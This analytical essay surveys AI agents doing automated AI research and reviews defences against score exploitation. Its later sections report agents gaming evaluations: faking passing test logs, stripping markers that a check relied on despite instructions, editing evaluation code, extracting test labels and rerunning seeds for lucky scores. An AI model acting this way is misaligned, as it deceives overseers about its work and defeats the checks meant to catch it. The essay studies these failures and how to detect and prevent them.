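The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They put in far more hours than two people can work in a week, and they were free to invent methods while the people tuned existing ones. They never had the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, so 0.97 is closer to a validation score than to a held-out result. The agents also cheated in several ways, which the next section covers. Still,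 a lucky pick is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the agents found several quite different methods that scored well above 0.23.

### One of the discovered methods

One of these methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust each weak label. It works as follows:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which reply is better. Use several wordings and both orders of the replies, and record how strongly it leans each time.
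2. For each example, note how confident the weak model was, which way the strong model leans on average, how much that lean varies between wordings, and whether the two models agree.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the weak model is wrong on each kind of example. This needs no correct labels, because the method looks for the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
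4. Combine the weak label, its estimated error rate and the strong model's lean into a probability for each reply.
5. Train the strong model on these probabilities, then use its new predictions to repeat the estimate and the training.

Suppose the weak model prefers reply A, while the strong model gives A only a 30% chance of being better. On examples like this one, the weak model is estimated to pick A 70% of the time when A really is better and 40% of the time when B is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

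$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = 0.43$$

The strong model therefore trains on a label of 43% for A instead of 100%. The method only works if the strong model's own predictions are already reasonably accurate.

### Directions, workflows and shared findings

Wen and colleagues found that their nine agents improved faster when each started from a different, loosely described direction. A team with no assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with assigned directions kept a wider range of ideas and ended with a higher PGR. But the agents did much worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work.

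Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow of proposing an idea, planning it, writing the code, testing it quickly, running the full training and analysing the result. Agents without a prescribed workflow often ran a small experiment first to check the assumption behind an idea, and ran the full training only if the assumption held. Wen and colleagues made these observations in development runs and did not test them at full scale.

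The best way to share findings was to copy them all into every agent's own folder. Agents that had to query a database tended to search by keyword and missed results they hadn't thought to look for. Meta-Harness similarly benefited from letting its explorer browse full logs.

### Mixed results on other tasks

Wen and colleagues tested whether the discoveries were general by applying two methods from the chat task to judging solutions to maths and coding problems. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on maths but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on code.

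Wen and colleagues also tried the method described above on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The untrained model's leanings were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they measured those leanings too crudely, because the model had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. They may be right, but nobody has yet shown that any of the nine agents' methods helps a production model.

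### Reducing ten alignment failures

A later study from the same group of researchers chose a problem with more immediate uses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would make small open models behave better. They covered ten kinds of failure, one at a time:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
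|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
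| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first wrote a literature survey. Five others then spent up to 48 hours proposing methods and sharing their results on a forum. Before each experiment, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model's answers. Training then took about half an hour on one chip.

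The score combines three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark $b$, it measures how much of the distance to a perfect score the training covered:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent can't do well by improving on only the easiest benchmark. If a method closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 4% on a third, the ordinary mean is 35% and the geometric mean is 22%. If it makes no progress on one of them, the overall score is zero.

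The top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in most cases reduced the failure in conversations where another model tried to provoke it. The gains varied a lot, with the best method closing 82% of the gap on deception but only 26% on sycophancy.

A search that used only one benchmark generalized badly. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimized for, but 2% and −12% on the two others, so the model got worse on one of them. Generalization depended heavily on how broad a set of benchmarks the score covered, and people had chosen those benchmarks.

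### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety research and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to write up an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues rightly say that the agents and the human researchers can't be compared directly. An experienced researcher with eight hours and no experiments did worse than a team of agents that could run experiments and learn from them, but a team of people who could do the same might also have beaten that researcher. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. Cost is a fairer basis for preferring the agents, since an agent cost about $4 an hour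 in model use and a researcher $150, though the agents also needed chips.

On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives in a neutral setting. The agent's version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything it read. The agents were good at finding refinements of this kind, but across the study they mostly stayed close to published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach.

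Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point didn't help. Chen and colleagues found similar performance in 30 runs that began with one and 30 that did not. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Those teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference was gone within about 20 attempts, and by the second half of the run they had mostly settled on one family. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that assigning directions helped, but they ran one team in each condition, while Chen and colleagues ran seven. Chen's agents were also told they could drop the human idea if something else worked better, which may explain why the range of ideas narrowed so quickly.

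### Side effects

The agents' methods had to pass a check on general knowledge, maths and following instructions, but the check was weak. A method failed only if the trained model's margin of error lay entirely below the untrained model's, which took a drop of about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method for reward hacking lowered the maths score by 10 points.

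Each drop was within its margin of error, so all ten passed the check. But if the methods had no real effect on following instructions, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand, the same as getting ten tails in a row. The results are not fully independent, because some of the methods started from the same model, but a real decline in instruction following still seems far more likely than bad luck.

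Chen and colleagues found a more familiar side effect when they used a single jailbreak benchmark as the score. A model can resist disguised harmful requests by refusing almost everything. An extra check for this rejected methods that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark, while the methods it accepted closed 29%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Without the check, the search would have favoured models that were safe mainly because they refused too much to be useful.

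Higher benchmark scores also stopped bringing better behaviour. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the adversarial conversations (lower is better), a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. The second half of the gains in benchmark score had no measurable benefit outside the benchmarks. This suggests that a team could stop such a search early and lose little, but the evidence is tentative because Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures.

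In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, training on only about 2,400 examples produced a model that scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the search had optimized for that same audit, and the early version had already had some training on alignment data, so the scores don't show that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of Anthropic's process.

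### A cheap score during the work, a hidden one at the end

The agents in both Anthropic studies could learn their real score after every attempt. In large-scale training this is usually impossible, because a full run takes too long. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under those conditions. An agent has four hours on one chip to improve the training algorithm in a research repository. It can check its ideas as often as it likes with a quick, approximate measure. Then it submits its code, which runs from scratch for up to 12 hours on most tasks, and a hidden evaluator scores the resulting model.

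There are ten repositories, including ones for teaching a model to write code, making it forget information, and training it to play a game. A score of 0.1 means that the agent matched the repository's original algorithm, and 1.0 is a perfect result. For a measure $x$ where higher is better, with original result $x_b$ and perfect result $x^*$, an improvement scores

$$0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{x - x_b}{x^* - x_b}$$

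Raising image-recognition accuracy from 68.6% to 69.6% scores 0.129. The scale is demanding because nobody expects these small models to reach 100%, so a respectable research result can receive a low score.

Across 290 attempts by six systems, the average score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. Two tasks account for most of the gain. On one, a game, several agents got a perfect score by abandoning reinforcement learning and instead training the model on optimal moves from a solver. On the other, many agents took a model that had lost some of its weights and made it much better at predicting text. Without these two tasks, the average is about 0.12.

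The number of failures doesn't depend on the scale. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent's code did worse than the code it started from, although often only slightly. Nineteen of these produced no usable model.

Chi and colleagues could identify what the agents had changed in 263 submissions. Of these, 141 altered only settings such as training length, learning rate or which saved model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example through its loss function or training signal, and averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the settings-only group. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the difference isn't purely an effect of the changes. But Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they restricted what agents could change in a search on sycophancy. Agents that could only vary the data closed at most 6% of the gap. Allowing one additional kind of training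 objective raised this to 19%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26%.

Agents made bolder changes when they reasoned more. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

### Rediscovering a human invention

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a harder test of originality, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a problem that a recent paper had solved, without access to the paper or the internet. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline.

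The human solution was SDPO, a method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding problem, the only feedback is whether the model's program worked. SDPO also uses the error message. It gives the model the message along with the failed attempt, then recalculates how likely the model would be to write each piece of that attempt. A piece that becomes much less likely was probably part of the mistake. The model then trains towards the revised probabilities, so it gets detailed feedback without a stronger teacher.

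Neither model found a method comparable to SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal training time it achieved 15%, and the model apparently got this gain by copying earlier methods it had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Chen and colleagues caught their agents doing the same thing: their monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, 26 of which were reruns aimed at getting a higher score by luck. Any search with a noisy evaluator rewards such reruns unless it penalizes repeats or retests the winner.

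Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of SDPO and got the highest score, but didn't mention where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Making a known method work in a new codebase was therefore hard, as well as having the idea.

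### Two research questions without a score

All of these tasks had a score to improve, but most research starts with a question and no agreed measure of success. Researchers have usually tested agents on such work by sending the agents' papers to reviewers who don't know who wrote them. The company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a 2025 conference workshop, and one passed the acceptance threshold. This is weak evidence, because conference reviewing is very inconsistent. When a leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

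In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data falls outside what a model for tabular data can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing chips.

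The human authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The literature reviews impressed them, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, but they chose their next steps poorly. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few detectors on small or artificial datasets and, when the detectors failed, argued that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called a "proof by example".

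The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and across 15 rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human authors, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the persona authors, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

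Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the researchers released the reviews and logs where they could, and a second attempt at the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, had much the same problems. That agent improved on the first by using a real dataset, but it used up its budget in two days, leaving almost nothing for writing the paper.

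### Task, model or scoring?

| Work | Model | Feedback during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Claude Opus 4.6 | The real score, without limit | PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for two people |
| Ten alignment failures | Claude Opus 4.8 | The real score after each attempt | Beat the best untested human idea on 7 of 7 |
| Ten research repositories | Six systems | A quick approximate score | 43% of attempts worse than the original code |
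| Rediscovering SDPO | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | The agent's own training runs | 15% of the human gain for Sol, no improvement for Fable 5 |
| Two open questions | Claude Opus 4.8 | Written reviews by AI | Both papers rejected |

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) attribute such results to the difference between work that a program can check and work that needs judgement. This explanation fits the first two rows and the last row well, but not the third and fourth, where the agents did poorly even though a program scored the tasks.

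Differences between models explain even less. Claude Opus 4.8 appears in both the second row and the last. Fable 5, which made no progress against SDPO, cut the number of steps needed to train a small language model from 3,290 to 2,726 in a test by the AI company Prime Intellect. That is 82% of the way to the human record of 2,600. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which might have hurt it in Epoch's test, but it did better than every other model in Prime Intellect's.

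Newer models do get better at a given task. In Vals AI's *rsi index*, agents have 24 hours to build a program that compresses a body of text. Claude Fable 5.1's program reached 1.356 bits per byte and Fable 5.2's reached 1.251, close to the 1.244 of an established specialist program. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast progress more generally in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn that this progress is getting harder to measure. High test scores don't guarantee good work, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the two open questions with these models.

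The type of feedback seems to explain the results better than which model was used or whether the agent had a score. An agent that can measure the real goal a hundred times doesn't need to judge well which idea to pursue, because it can try them all and keep the best. If it gets only one hidden test at the end, it has to predict which change will still work in a longer run. A written review is even less useful, because it can identify a flaw without showing which of two new plans is better.

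The other difference is whether the right combination of known methods is enough. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its runs, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. Combining them was enough to make the step-count record attainable. In Epoch's test, the agents had plenty of training runs but needed an idea that went beyond the methods they knew, and taking more measurements didn't help them find one.

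The human baselines also differ, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. SDPO is a successful invention that Epoch picked from everything researchers had recently published. The people in the two Anthropic studies had a week to tune old methods or a day to write down an untested idea. An average researcher given Epoch's task might not have come close to SDPO either.

No experiment has yet varied the feedback while keeping the question and the model the same. The data question from Kirgis and colleagues would suit such a test. A program could score a detector by counting its correct alarms on hidden datasets, and the same agent could attempt the question with and without that score. If the agent did much better with the score, finding ways to measure research goals would matter more than waiting for better models.

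How much this speeds up research depends on what share of the work remains hard to score. Kapoor and Narayanan point to Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If agents did half of the work a hundred times faster and the other half took as long as before, a project would still take 50.5% of its original time, so the overall speed would not quite double.

Errors in the unscored half can also go unnoticed. The failures in the persona and data papers were noticed because people who had spent months on the same questions read them closely. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research has no such readers. Even agents that passed every available test of honesty and competence could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with an error that neither they nor the people checking it can find. The developers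 would then go ahead with a model they wrongly believed to be aligned.

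## How a search exploits its score

A winning candidate may have done the task properly but been lucky on the search set, or it may have raised its score by doing something other than the task, which is called reward hacking. Measuring the winner again exposes luck, because a lucky program usually scores lower the second time, but it often misses reward hacking, because a program that cheats can get the same high score every time.

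### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a program can answer 60% of all the questions it might face, and an evaluator tests it on 30 of them picked at random. The score varies from one test to another, with a standard error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{30}} \approx 0.089$$

or about 9 percentage points. Now suppose a search produces 20 programs like this one, all equally good, and tests each on 30 questions of its own. The search returns the program with the highest score, which will be about 77% on average. The winner is no better than the other 19, so its score is about 17 points too high.

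When the number of candidates $n$ is large, the best score overstates the truth by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ on average. This is because the chance that a score lands more than $t$ standard errors above the truth shrinks roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$, and the best of $n$ scores tends to lie near the level that only one score in $n$ passes. Setting $e^{-t^2/2} = 1/n$ gives $t = \sqrt{2\ln n}$. This approximation is too high for small searches, so the table also gives the exact average for normally distributed errors.

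| Candidates | Exact overstatement | $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 points | 16 points |
| 20 | 17 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 22 points | 27 points |
| 1,000 | 29 points | 33 points |

The overstatement is already 17 points with 20 candidates, and going to 1,000 adds only 12 more. Adding questions is a better way to reduce it than testing fewer candidates, because quadrupling the number of questions halves both $\sigma$ and the overstatement.

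### Shared questions and repeated runs

Most searches test every candidate on the same questions, which reduces how much luck inflates the winner's score. An easy set of questions raises all the scores together, so it doesn't help one candidate beat another. Only luck that differs between candidates inflates the winner's score. If every candidate has a 90% chance of answering each question in one half of the set correctly and a 30% chance in the other half, each still averages 60%. But on this fixed set, a candidate's score varies by only 7 points, and the best of 20 looks 13 points too good instead of 17.

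Repeated runs shrink the error further by averaging out the randomness in the model's answers. With 64 independent runs per candidate, the variation falls by a factor of eight, and the winner's score is less than 2 points too high.

That figure is optimistic because it assumes that the same questions are hard for every candidate, but one candidate may happen to suit these 30 questions better than other candidates do. Removing that advantage requires more questions, because more runs on the same ones, like the 64 repeats in AutoTTS, leave it in place.

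Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how much. Let $s$ be the spread of the candidates' true accuracies and $e$ the noise in each score that other candidates don't share. The genuine part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is then, on average, the fraction

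$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

If a search compares 20 candidates whose true accuracies vary by 3 points, and their measured scores have 9 points of noise, the winner will lead the average candidate by about 18 points. Fewer than 2 of those points reflect a difference in true accuracy. With ten times as many questions, the noise falls to about 2.8 points and the lead shrinks to about 8 points, but 4 of them are real. In this example, a bigger search set makes the reported score more accurate and also helps the search find a better program.

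### What happens over many rounds

Hu and Tang measured the bias in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current version. The loop scored the versions on the same small set of questions in every round, as most such systems do. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 other questions.

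The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the true accuracy with 16 questions in the search set, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. Two widely used prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, also overstated their gains with 16 questions, by 26 and 7 points respectively.

After the first rewrite, most new versions were harmful, and only 4% to 39%, depending on the setting, were better than the instruction they would replace. This makes selection riskier, because a rewrite that outscores the current version is more likely to be a bad one that scored well by chance. But once a lucky rewrite is accepted, later ones have to beat its inflated score, as in AIDE², the system that rewrites a research agent. Hu and Tang suggest that this can lock in a mediocre instruction and block both good and bad rewrites. Later rewrites in their loops overstated their gains less than the formula predicts, which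 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

They also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including one that chose the winner on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. None reliably produced better instructions over a whole run. The result was similar for AIDE², where Srikanth and colleagues list at least five rejected rewrites that would have made the agent less likely to rely on a narrow lead.

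Statistical corrections can also go too far. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same bias in randomized experiments, finds that it is largest when samples are small and the options nearly tie. In those cases, some corrections make the winner look worse than it is. When one option is clearly better, the uncorrected estimate is often the most accurate.

Measuring the bias is easier than preventing it. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used, which removed the bias on average. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so even an unbiased test of this size can't confirm a small gain.

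### What the cheats look like

The agents that worked on weak-to-strong training, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's faulty labels, cheated in several ways. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove exploitable patterns from the data, but the agents found others. In the maths data, the most common answer to a problem was often right. In the coding data, the agents learned to recognise which language model had written a solution and which models tended to write wrong ones. They also ran the coding solutions to see which ones worked. These methods produce good labels without using the weak model's supervision or the strong model's own knowledge, which the experiment was meant to study.

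The agents also exploited the scoring. They trained with many random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run), kept the luckiest result, and used that model to train the next one. Selection bias becomes a form of reward hacking here, because the agent repeats the experiment in order to get lucky. They also extracted the correct labels of a few test examples from the scoring service. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

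*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one chip to train a small model for a particular benchmark. The agents could choose their data and methods, but the rules prohibited training on the benchmark's test data or submitting a different model. Some agents loaded the test data directly. Others copied test questions into their scripts and called them synthetic examples, or wrote training data to match the questions their model had failed. One gave up on training and submitted a finished model that someone else had trained. In an earlier version of the test, an agent edited the evaluation code to raise its score.

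Some of these cases may be honest mistakes. One benchmark's test data appears online under the label "train", so an agent that used it may have mistaken it for training data. But in another case, an agent copied functions from a test and changed only their names, which looks like an attempt to hide the copying.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own harness, defeated a check for fake tool use. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent sometimes claimed to have tested its code when it had only written a fake log in which every test passed. The log then became part of its input, and it continued as if its changes worked. The researchers scored agents on how well they avoided this and had the search improve that score. Many of the resulting agents had real solutions, but in some cases the agent removed the markers that the check used to detect fake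 tool use, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone, and one such agent got a perfect score.

The fake logs may have been ordinary errors, since language models often make things up. Removing the markers is a clearer case of reward hacking, because it raised the honesty score while making the pretending harder to detect.

### How often it happens

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports some of the highest rates of score exploitation. It covers three frontier models in five agent configurations and thousands of runs. The agents improved either code for graphics chips or solutions to optimisation contests. They could see their scores on public tasks but not on a hidden set of more realistic ones. In 73.8% of the graphics-chip runs and 46.8% of the contest runs, the public score improved and the hidden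 one did not. The rate rose with the length of the search, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but that is too broad, because an agent would produce the same pattern if it picked a lucky solution or unintentionally overfit to the public tasks. The figures show how often a rising score was misleading, but the share of cases that involved cheating in the usual sense is probably lower.

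*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures a similar gap on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents could see tests that check each feature separately, but not tests that use several features together. The hidden tests added no new requirements. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of the programs failed the hidden ones. The gap tended to be larger on big projects, and in the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. More search steps did not reliably close it.

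One agent clearly cheated by writing a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. An agent that builds each feature properly but fails to connect them has done the job badly without cheating. Weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, which suggests that much of the gap comes from lack of skill.

*BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of whether agents will take a shortcut on purpose, because it offers them one they don't need. It consists of three prediction tasks, each with a planted flaw in the data. In one, the same people or devices appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. In another, the training data contains near-copies of test examples. In the third, the labels are random, so an honest agent can only report that there is nothing to learn.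 The shortcuts don't work on a hidden test.

Across seven agents, two AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the first task, 72.5% on the second and 16.3% on the coin flips. It was still 54.0% in the half of the runs where agents had an explicit rule against such shortcuts; in the other half, they were simply asked to get the best public score. Most agents also seemed to know about the problem. For six of the seven, another judge found signs of awareness in at least 88% of the runs that both original judges had called hacking.

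Studies that look for broken rules report lower rates. Rank and colleagues had a language model inspect each run's code and data, and it raised 23 flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, received 12 of them in 84 runs. They take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their results give that idea little support, because the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no flags and some much weaker agents had several.

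The lowest rate comes from a test with strong protections. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents for maths, science, programming and command-line work. They ran 39 combinations of model and task three times each, and an auditing agent flagged five of the 117 runs. None of the five managed to raise its final score. In a separate stress test, the researchers withheld the password that the new agent needed to call a language model, which made the task almost impossible to do honestly. Seven of eight runs broke the rules.

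These rates range from 4% to 74%, mostly because the studies count different things. Comparing visible with hidden scores catches every misleading result, including those where the agent broke no rules, while auditing catches only the rule-breaking that the auditor notices. The higher rates are more useful for deciding whether to trust a reported gain, but deciding how closely to watch the agents requires the audits.

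### Hidden tests and protected evaluators

Hidden tests are the most useful defence in these studies, and nearly all the figures above depend on them. They work when the exploit doesn't carry over to them. During the development of the Meta-Agent Challenge, one agent recovered the answers to all 591 practice questions through the evaluator's error messages. This didn't help it on the final test, which used different questions.

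Hidden tests fail when they have the same flaw as the visible one. Wen and colleagues set aside harder maths and coding problems to catch methods that did not generalize, but the dataset shortcuts worked on those too. A hidden test also loses some of its value each time a search uses it to choose a winner. The winning private grade in AIDE², for example, came after 99 proposed rewrites and is subject to the selection bias described above, so the outside benchmarks were also needed.

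Putting the evaluator where the agent can't edit it stops the crudest cheats. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) found in *RewardHackingAgents* that agents often tampered with evaluation code in their own workspace, and that locking the code curbed this but required more computing. According to Prasad and colleagues, the study found tampering in about half of ordinary runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine could defeat the check on its tool use because the check relied on markers in code the system was allowed to change.

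The Meta-Agent Challenge goes further by keeping the agent and the answers in separate isolated environments. The password for the final test enters the agent's environment only after the agent has finished. These precautions probably explain why none of the five flagged runs gained anything. But isolation can't protect information that an agent can infer from its scores. The weak-to-strong agents extracted labels using only the scores that a remote service returned.

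### Fewer submissions or new data

Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often an agent could submit work for scoring suppressed the cheating only when the limit was extreme, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same hacks again.

Limiting how often agents can call the evaluator may reduce their performance less than one would expect. Lu and colleagues found that the number of calls hardly predicted how well an agent did, and that the better agents waited longer between calls. However, this is only a correlation, and their agents were mostly combining known techniques. Frequent scoring helped the weak-to-strong agents find good methods, but also gave them the information they needed to cheat.

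Wen and colleagues conclude that people should test discovered methods on entirely new datasets. Their own methods had mixed results outside the chat task, which shows why this is needed. The new data must also differ in a way that removes the shortcut, because a second maths collection in which the most common answer is usually correct would still reward it. The safest test is to run the program in the setting where people intend to use it. This is often impractical during a search but may be feasible for a single winning program.

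### Asking agents not to cheat

Instructions are easy to add but not very effective. The rule against shortcuts in *BaitBench* lowered the hacking rate by 6.2 points on average. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, but four of the seven agents showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. The hacking rate was 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it.

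The workshop study had more mixed results with a similar method, in which the agent reviews its own work at random moments or after a suspicious jump in score. These reviews cut hacking on graphics-chip code by 17 to 19 points in some cases. On the optimisation contests they had no consistent benefit, and in some settings hacking increased.

Agents may also lose track of a rule during a long run. In *PostTrainBench*, one agent noted early on that it was not allowed to use a paid model to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it used that model anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. If so, repeating the rule might have helped, but blocking access to the model would have been more reliable.

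### Reading the winning code

Reading the code can reveal cheating that doesn't show in the score. Sakana AI found the missing markers because the Darwin Gödel Machine records every change to every agent, so a person could see which edit had produced the perfect score and what it had removed. The table of answers in *SpecBench* would also be obvious to anyone who opened the file, although its results on the visible tests looked excellent.

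A person can read the AutoTTS controller in an afternoon, but a search over operating-system kernels produces too many programs for a person to read them all. Most of the studies therefore use language models as auditors, and the evidence that these auditors are reliable is encouraging but thin. In the Meta-Agent Challenge's stress test, the auditor agreed with a human on all eight runs. However, seven of the eight were violations, so an auditor that flagged every run would have been right about seven.

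*BaitBench* reports a larger check, in which two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. They agreed much less on the coin-flip task, where one flagged 11.7% of runs as hacking and the other 21.0%. Prasad and colleagues found no significant sign that either judge was lenient towards agents built on its own family of models. But both judges could see the hidden scores, which make many hacks easy to spot. An auditor without those scores has to recognise hacks from the code and logs alone, and may miss subtle ones.

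### Less hacking in the agents AIDE² found

AIDE² is a counterexample to the idea, suggested by the results above, that selecting agents by score should make them better at cheating. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on writing fast code for graphics chips, a task type the search had not included. Each agent saw how much faster its code ran in isolation. The researchers then used the code to train three small neural networks and measured the speedup there.

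The experiment covered 38 combinations of a piece of code and a network, with speedups averaged over three runs. A combination counted as reward hacking if the code was more than 2% faster in isolation but either kept less than half of that speedup in real training or crashed.

| Agent | Rate of reward hacking | Combinations out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀, the starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 39% | 15 |
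| AIDE₈₅, the final agent | 32% | 12 |
| Human-tuned agent | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors, which is decent evidence of a real change. The lead over the human-tuned agent is only three combinations and could easily be chance. The definition of hacking is also broad, like those in *SpecBench* and the workshop study. Code written in good faith counts as hacking if it turns out to be slow in real use, and an agent that never achieves a speedup can't be counted. The result shows that the final agent's speedups held up more often, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that the agent was less inclined to cheat.

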